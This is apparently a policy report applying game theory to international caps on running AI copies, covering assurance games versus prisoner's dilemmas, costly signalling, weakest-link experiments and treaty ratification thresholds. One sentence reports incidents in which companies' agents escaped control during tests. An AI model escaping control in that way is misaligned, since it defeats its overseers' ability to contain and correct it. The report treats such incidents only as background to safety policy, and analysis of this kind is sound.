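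Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) did too, arguing that no lab can risk slowing down alone. But that is also true in an assurance game. Hassabis's answer doesn't distinguish the two games either, since a party in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. It would be more revealing to ask him whether he would stay paused if all the others had stopped and he could carry on without their noticing.

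In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. The signers ask the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but they don't ask any company to slow down now. According to a passage reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

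The appeals became more direct in September. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the labs had shared safety standards. Lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to negotiate a joint framework that third parties could verify. Then *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown, as mentioned earlier, and added that progress would still seem fast.

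Some critics distrust the motives behind these calls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei, but also that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

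This is a good reason for the public and smaller competitors to be wary, but it does not show that the leaders would break an agreement. If a mutual slowdown protects a firm's lead, R is higher for that firm, and it needs less trust. Raising R from 0 to 2 in the assurance example lowers p* from 50% to 33%. This self-interest makes a promise to slow down more believable, provided the other parties also gain, which a firm that is behind may not.

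Other critics expect a rival to press ahead. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. His claim that China would not pause is about p, and his claim about China pulling ahead is about S. If S were −27 instead of −9, p* would be 20/22, or 91%. A government with those payoffs would still be in an assurance game and prefer that both sides hold back, but it would race unless it was about 91% sure that the other side would hold back.

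Even firms that kept a promise to train new models more slowly might break a cap on copies, because they could use the spare chips to run more copies of their existing models.

### Why a promise reveals little

In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann questions whether talk helps even when both players prefer the same equilibrium. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player therefore needs to be at least 87.5% sure that the other will cooperate before doing the same. Promising to cooperate before the game doesn't provide that assurance. A player who doesn't intend to cooperate still wants the other to, because 8 is better than 7, and so would make the same promise as a player who does. Hearing the promise is therefore no reason to become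 more confident.

The copy model has the same property whatever the numbers. For a party that plans to break the cap, the rival's restraint is worth

T − P = (a + b − h1) − (b − h2) = a + (h2 − h1),

which is positive as long as a second violator does not reduce the harm. In the assurance example it is 5. A party that plans to keep the cap gains 9 from its rival's restraint, so it has more reason to make a promise, but both have reason enough.

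Aumann's conclusion may be too strong for people. Gary Charness tested it in the laboratory in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that messages helped players cooperate when they sent the message before choosing what to do. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talk can help in theory, because if players who always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium with talk in which an arms race almost never happens. But in that equilibrium the most aggressive players send the same friendly message as the peaceful ones, so the message reassures moderately suspicious players but doesn't reveal who is dangerous.

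### What would a costly signal of restraint be?

Kydd argues that a trustworthy party can reduce mistrust by making a concession that would be too damaging for an exploitative party to make. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) applies this idea to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without waiting for the West to do the same. These cuts would have been a much greater sacrifice for a government that planned to invade Western Europe than for one that did not.

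Suppose B wants to convince A that it will keep the cap, and both will break the cap if B fails to convince A. If B is in the assurance game, convincing A raises its payoff from −7 to 0, so B would give up as much as 7 to do it. If B is in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, it would break the cap once A trusted it, which raises its payoff from −4 to 1, so it would give up as much as 5. An act that lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount therefore has to lower them by between 5 and 7 to show which type B is.

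If 500 copies earn 1 a year, B would have to keep them switched off for more than five years to give up that much. A would also have trouble interpreting the gesture, because B might lack customers for the copies' work and could restart them within minutes.

A small trial of the cap would not reveal much either. Suppose the parties first apply it to a share s of what is at stake, and to the rest only if both comply. An exploitative B can comply in the trial and break the cap afterwards, which gives it 1 − s. If it breaks the cap in the trial, it gets s − 4(1 − s). That is the better choice for B only if s is more than five-sixths, and a trial that large would risk most of what A hoped to protect.

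A firm that means to keep the cap can convince its rival with less sacrifice if it chooses an act that would hurt a violator more. For example, it could let inspectors count its running copies before its rival agrees to do so. It would lose some privacy and, if it were running 1,500 copies instead of the permitted 1,000, the chance to cheat unnoticed. A firm that posts a forfeitable bond, like the one in the prisoner's dilemma above, loses little more than the interest if it keeps the cap, but the whole bond if it breaks it. Selling spare chips reveals less about a firm's intentions, because an exploitative firm might also sell them if that persuaded its rival to hold back. The sale would still reassure the rival by making a breach harder, but only if the seller could not rent other chips the next day.

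Firms have already taken some actions that go beyond talk. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic paused training in late July, after a series of incidents in which companies' agents escaped control during tests. A pause costs money, but a firm with no interest in restraint might have done the same to avoid lawsuits or to repair a system that threatened its own business. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards the laws Amodei wants. A rival judging such actions should ask how much more a firm that planned to race would have lost by taking them. For copying, the strongest evidence would come from a firm that had customers waiting and chips to spare, but let outsiders confirm, month after month, that it was running no more than 1,000 copies.

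## What changes when the parties are many or unequal?

So far this report has covered two parties, usually equal ones. A real copy cap would probably need several firms or states to join, and some of them would gain more than others by breaking it.

### One violator among many

In the assurance game with harms of 6 and 8, a party should keep the cap if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. Suppose instead that there are n parties and a single violator spoils the cap for all of them. With the same payoffs, a party has to be more than 50% sure that all the others will keep the cap. If each of the others keeps it with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that they all do is q^(n − 1). The table gives the q that a party needs for two levels of required confidence.

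| Parties | Each other party's reliability, if 50% confidence is enough | The same, if it takes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |
| 20 | 96% | 99% |

A single rival that is 90% reliable is trustworthy enough in either column, but with 19 such rivals, the chance that all of them keep the cap is 14%.

The assumption of independence probably overstates the problem. Parties follow the same news and watch each other, so they will tend to keep or break the cap together. If the others always acted together, 50% would be enough for any number of parties.

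Some slack in the cap would also seem to help. If ten parties are each 90% reliable, each party faces a 39% chance that all nine others comply and a 77% chance that at least eight do. But if the cap can survive one violator, every party would like to be that violator. The result is a many-player version of chicken, in which one party breaks the cap and the rest put up with it.

The number of parties matters in another way if each violator does equal harm. Suppose every party suffers a harm of 10 if all break the cap, and each gains 4 by breaking it. With two parties, each violator does a harm of 5 to itself and to the other, so both do best to keep the cap. With three, each violator does a harm of only 3.3 to each party, which is less than its gain of 4, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With twenty, a violator does a harm of only 0.5 to itself and to each of the other nineteen.

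### Experiments with a weakest link

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested how people behave when the least cooperative member of a group sets the result for everyone. Groups of 14 to 16 students played several rounds without talking to each other. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

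0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Choosing 1 was safe because it paid $0.70 whatever the others did. If the only options were 1 and 7, choosing 7 would pay more on average only if a student were more than 50% sure that everyone else would choose it too. In a group of 16, each of the other 15 would have to be about 95% likely to choose 7.

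Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that the students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of them had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, it fell faster than before, with 84% at the lowest effort within five rounds. A cap on AI copies set far above the number anyone wants to run would likewise require no sacrifice, so compliance with it would be weak evidence that the parties would keep to a tighter one.

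Pairs of students played for the same payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, choices drifted with no clear trend, so having only two players was not enough to produce high effort. In a fixed pair, a student could choose a high effort to encourage the other to do the same next time. Crawford thinks the fixed pairs were the only treatment in which students tried to influence each other's later choices.

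Devetag and Ortmann (2006) survey such experiments in *When and Why?* and report that other experimenters found the same collapse in groups of 6 to 14. They still conclude that failure to coordinate is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when the reward for full cooperation was larger, and some did better when they had more rounds or could raise their effort in smaller steps. A cap might also work better if it began with a modest cut and tightened slowly.

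Talking also helped players coordinate. In one game in the survey, two players get 1,000 each if both take a risk, while a player who plays safe gets 800 regardless. Players often failed to coordinate when only one could send a message, but two-way messages eliminated the failures. This is encouraging because each player needed to be 80% sure that the other would take the risk. But a party that plans to break a copy cap has a reason to lie about it, unlike a player who planned to play safe and would get 800 whatever the other did.

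### When one party gains more than the other

Suppose a leader gains 2 by breaking the cap and a laggard gains 6, whether or not the other has already broken it. The first violator causes a harm of 4.

| Total harm | Added harm | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | keeps the cap whatever the laggard does | breaks it whatever the leader does | only the laggard breaks it |
| 5 | 1 | keeps it only if the laggard does | breaks it whatever the leader does | both break it |

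Neither row is a standard game, because the two parties have different motives. In the second row, the leader has the motives of a player in an assurance game, and the laggard has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring the leader would achieve nothing, because it is right to fear the laggard. The first row resembles the "Subversion" world in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader pauses and the state behind it races.

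In the second row, the leader has less reason to keep the cap, but it also has a credible threat. A laggard that breaks the cap alone gains 6 − 4 = 2. If the leader quickly does the same, the laggard gets 6 − 5 = 1, minus whatever it loses to the leader. If that loss is 1.5, the laggard ends up at −0.5 and would have done better to keep the cap. Quick detection could therefore restrain the laggard when the total harm is 5, but not when it is 8, because the leader would then not want to respond.

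The leader could also pay the laggard to comply. The laggard needs a little more than 2 to give up its breach, and the leader loses at least 4 from the breach, so a payment of 3 would leave both better off. A higher limit for the laggard could serve the same purpose. But only the laggard knows what it would gain from the breach, and it can exaggerate that gain to ask for more.

Either the leading firm or one behind it could have more to gain from extra copies. A firm with a weaker model might make up for it by running more copies, but only if it has the chips. The leader may have the most spare chips and waiting customers, in which case it is the one that needs a reason to limit its copies.

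### Falling behind in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival's lead. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis included 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

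Choosing Unsafe also earned more points right away. In each round, each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

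A single round is a deadlock, because Unsafe is always the better choice and both players earn more if both choose it. But over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Both therefore do better if both always choose Safe once the maximum risk of a setback exceeds about 13%. The table gives a player's expected points if each player makes the same choice throughout.

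| Maximum risk | Both Safe | It alone Unsafe | Both Unsafe | It alone Safe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | assurance game |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma between 13% and 51.5%, and above 92% Safe is the best choice whatever the rival does. Two firms under a copy cap could face the same contrast between the short and long run. Both might earn more in any one quarter by running extra copies, even though doing so for years would leave both worse off.

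The participants' choices did not match the table. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. By the formula for required confidence, a player needs to be 68% sure of a Safe rival at 60% risk but only 3% sure at 90%, yet the higher risk made no difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the increase from 60% to 90% would affect people's choices, and that their general willingness to gamble would too, but neither did.

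One explanation is that players could switch between rounds. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises the expected total from 59 to about 99. A small breach can be very tempting if a tiny lead wins the whole prize. Competition in copying has no finish line, so a firm that ran ten extra copies would normally gain much less.

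The clearest pattern was imitation. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, after allowing for the participant's own last choice and the gap between the two players. The evidence that falling behind causes recklessness is weaker than the title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated association was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

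The setback in this race also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Harm from selection would fall on rivals too, so the experiment leaves out the harm that one party's breach does to another.

### Firms inside states, and governments facing elections

A state that joins a copy cap usually promises to limit copies that other people run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would oblige each state to stop every organisation in its jurisdiction from training AI above a threshold. A copy cap would need a similar duty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, instead lets its parties choose how to treat the private sector, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If a copy cap offered that choice, a state could comply by limiting only government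 copies while its firms ran as many as they liked.

If one firm's breach puts its state in breach, each additional firm makes the state less likely to comply. If each firm has an independent 97% chance of complying, a state with five firms has an 86% chance of complying, and a state with ten has a 74% chance. A rival that needs 80% confidence could trust the first state but not the second. A limit on the national total would be easier to meet than a limit on each firm, because one firm's excess could be offset by another firm running fewer copies than its share.

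A government can use fines to get its own firms out of a prisoner's dilemma, but it may not want to. When a firm breaches the limit, the government shares in the gain through taxes and military strength, and it can blame the firm if inspectors find out. Severe fines could therefore go unused, and other states would have to monitor how a government enforces its rules as well as how many copies its firms run.

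Elections make governments give less weight to the future. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ at 0.9, a grim trigger deterred violations that stayed hidden for up to 15 periods. Suppose a government cares only about the periods in which it holds office, and has an 80% chance of surviving each one. Its δ is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the grim trigger deters a violation only if others would discover it within 4 periods. Rivals also have to guess what the next government will do, which limits how far they can rely on the current one's promises.

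Firms may try to influence the terms of a cap as well as the decision to obey it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which considers how such agreements should loosen over time, Finke (2026) expects firms with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not this makes AI safer. Others may work to keep the limits after the danger has passed. If a copy cap rose once a test found few harmful variants, for example, firms would have a reason to develop variants that pass the test.

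### Newcomers who never signed

A cap agreed among today's leaders in AI may not bind those who catch up later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States alone stopped advancing, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates concern the quality of AI systems. But a newcomer to large-scale copying could start from someone else's published weights, and would then need only chips and electricity.

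An outsider that copies without limit affects the members as a violator would, but it has broken no promise. The members would do best to abandon the cap in the assurance game, but to keep it in chicken, even though the outsider would profit.

Members could try to limit outsiders' computing power. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, states would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone outside the treaty, and only members could own large numbers of them. This would also give outsiders a reason to join. *An International Agreement* similarly offers members security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and relies on sanctions against those who stay out. Both proposals also allow members to disrupt forbidden projects if other measures fail. That threat might be believable against a project to build superintelligence, but few governments would attack a data centre for running too many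 copies of an ordinary AI, such as a customer-service agent.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

A treaty among states has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members do better by staying in than by leaving. Barrett (1994) modelled such treaties in two ways in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and found in both that they achieve little when many countries share a resource.

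Suppose 20 states can each gain 4 in extra output, but no advantage over rivals, by running extra copies. Each state that does so causes a harm of 0.6 to every state. Assume that members of a treaty obey it, but give it up if they would do better without it.

| States in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −8.0 |
| 6 | −8.4 | −4.4 |
| 7 | −7.8 | −3.8 |
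| 8 | −7.2 | −3.2 |
| 20 | 0 | – |

Six members would do better to give up the treaty, because each gets −8.4 with it and −8 without it. Seven would keep it, as each gains 0.2. An eighth would leave, since it could get −3.8 outside while the other seven kept to the treaty. Only seven states therefore stay in, although each of the 20 would gain 8 if they all joined.

The size of a stable treaty depends on the payoffs. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, but finds that three can be too many for some problems while 200 count as small for others. In the example, all 20 states would join if each violator caused a harm of 0.21. But each state would then gain only 0.2 from the treaty, because the harm it avoided would barely exceed the output it gave up.

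One remedy is a treaty that takes effect only after enough states have ratified it. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015) reports that almost all environmental treaties have such a rule. If the treaty in the example required all 20 states, any state that left would end it, so each state would get 0 by staying and −8 by leaving.

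In an assurance game, the rule lets a state ratify without the risk of being the only one to hold back, because the cap binds no state until all have ratified. When 19 of 20 have ratified, the last one chooses between everyone keeping the cap and probably nobody keeping it. It prefers the first, and the states that decide earlier can foresee this.

The number of ratifications needed to bring a treaty into force has to fit the number of states that could spoil the cap. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty to limit the computing power that developers use for training. It would take effect 60 days after the second ratification and bind each later state 30 days after that state ratified. This would work well if only two states could build dangerous systems and both ratified first. If 20 could, the second to ratify would bind itself and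 one other while 18 remained free, so each might wait for another state to go second. Two states with hardly any AI chips could also bring the treaty into force.

A threshold can specify which states must join as well as how many. The Council of Europe's convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by members of the Council. For a copy cap, the drafters could require ratification by states that together hold, say, 95% of the world's AI chips. But if the treaty cannot start without a particular state, that state can demand concessions for joining. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* finds that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power may obtain a rule that lets it stay out. A single exemption of this kind may defeat a copy cap if one violator is enough to spoil it.

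In a prisoner's dilemma, such a rule can get states to join the treaty but not to obey it. With the two-party payoffs used earlier, both states would ratify, because mutual restraint is worth 0 and mutual copying −4. Once the treaty was in force, each could get 1 by secretly breaking it. Deterring this would still require quick detection and a punishment the states were willing to carry out. With many members, the threat of punishment is less credible. If one state of 20 breaks the cap and the other 19 respond by abandoning it, they hurt themselves too, so they may prefer to forgive the violator and start again. Barrett's repeated model allows only treaties that survive this temptation to renegotiate.

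Even honest members need to be able to withdraw if an outsider catches up. Miotti's draft allows withdrawal on six months' notice, while the If Anyone Builds It draft requires twelve. Finke recommends four, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. With a twelve-month notice period, a newcomer could build a data centre and run it for eight months before a member could lawfully respond. A member with spare chips already in place might break the cap instead.
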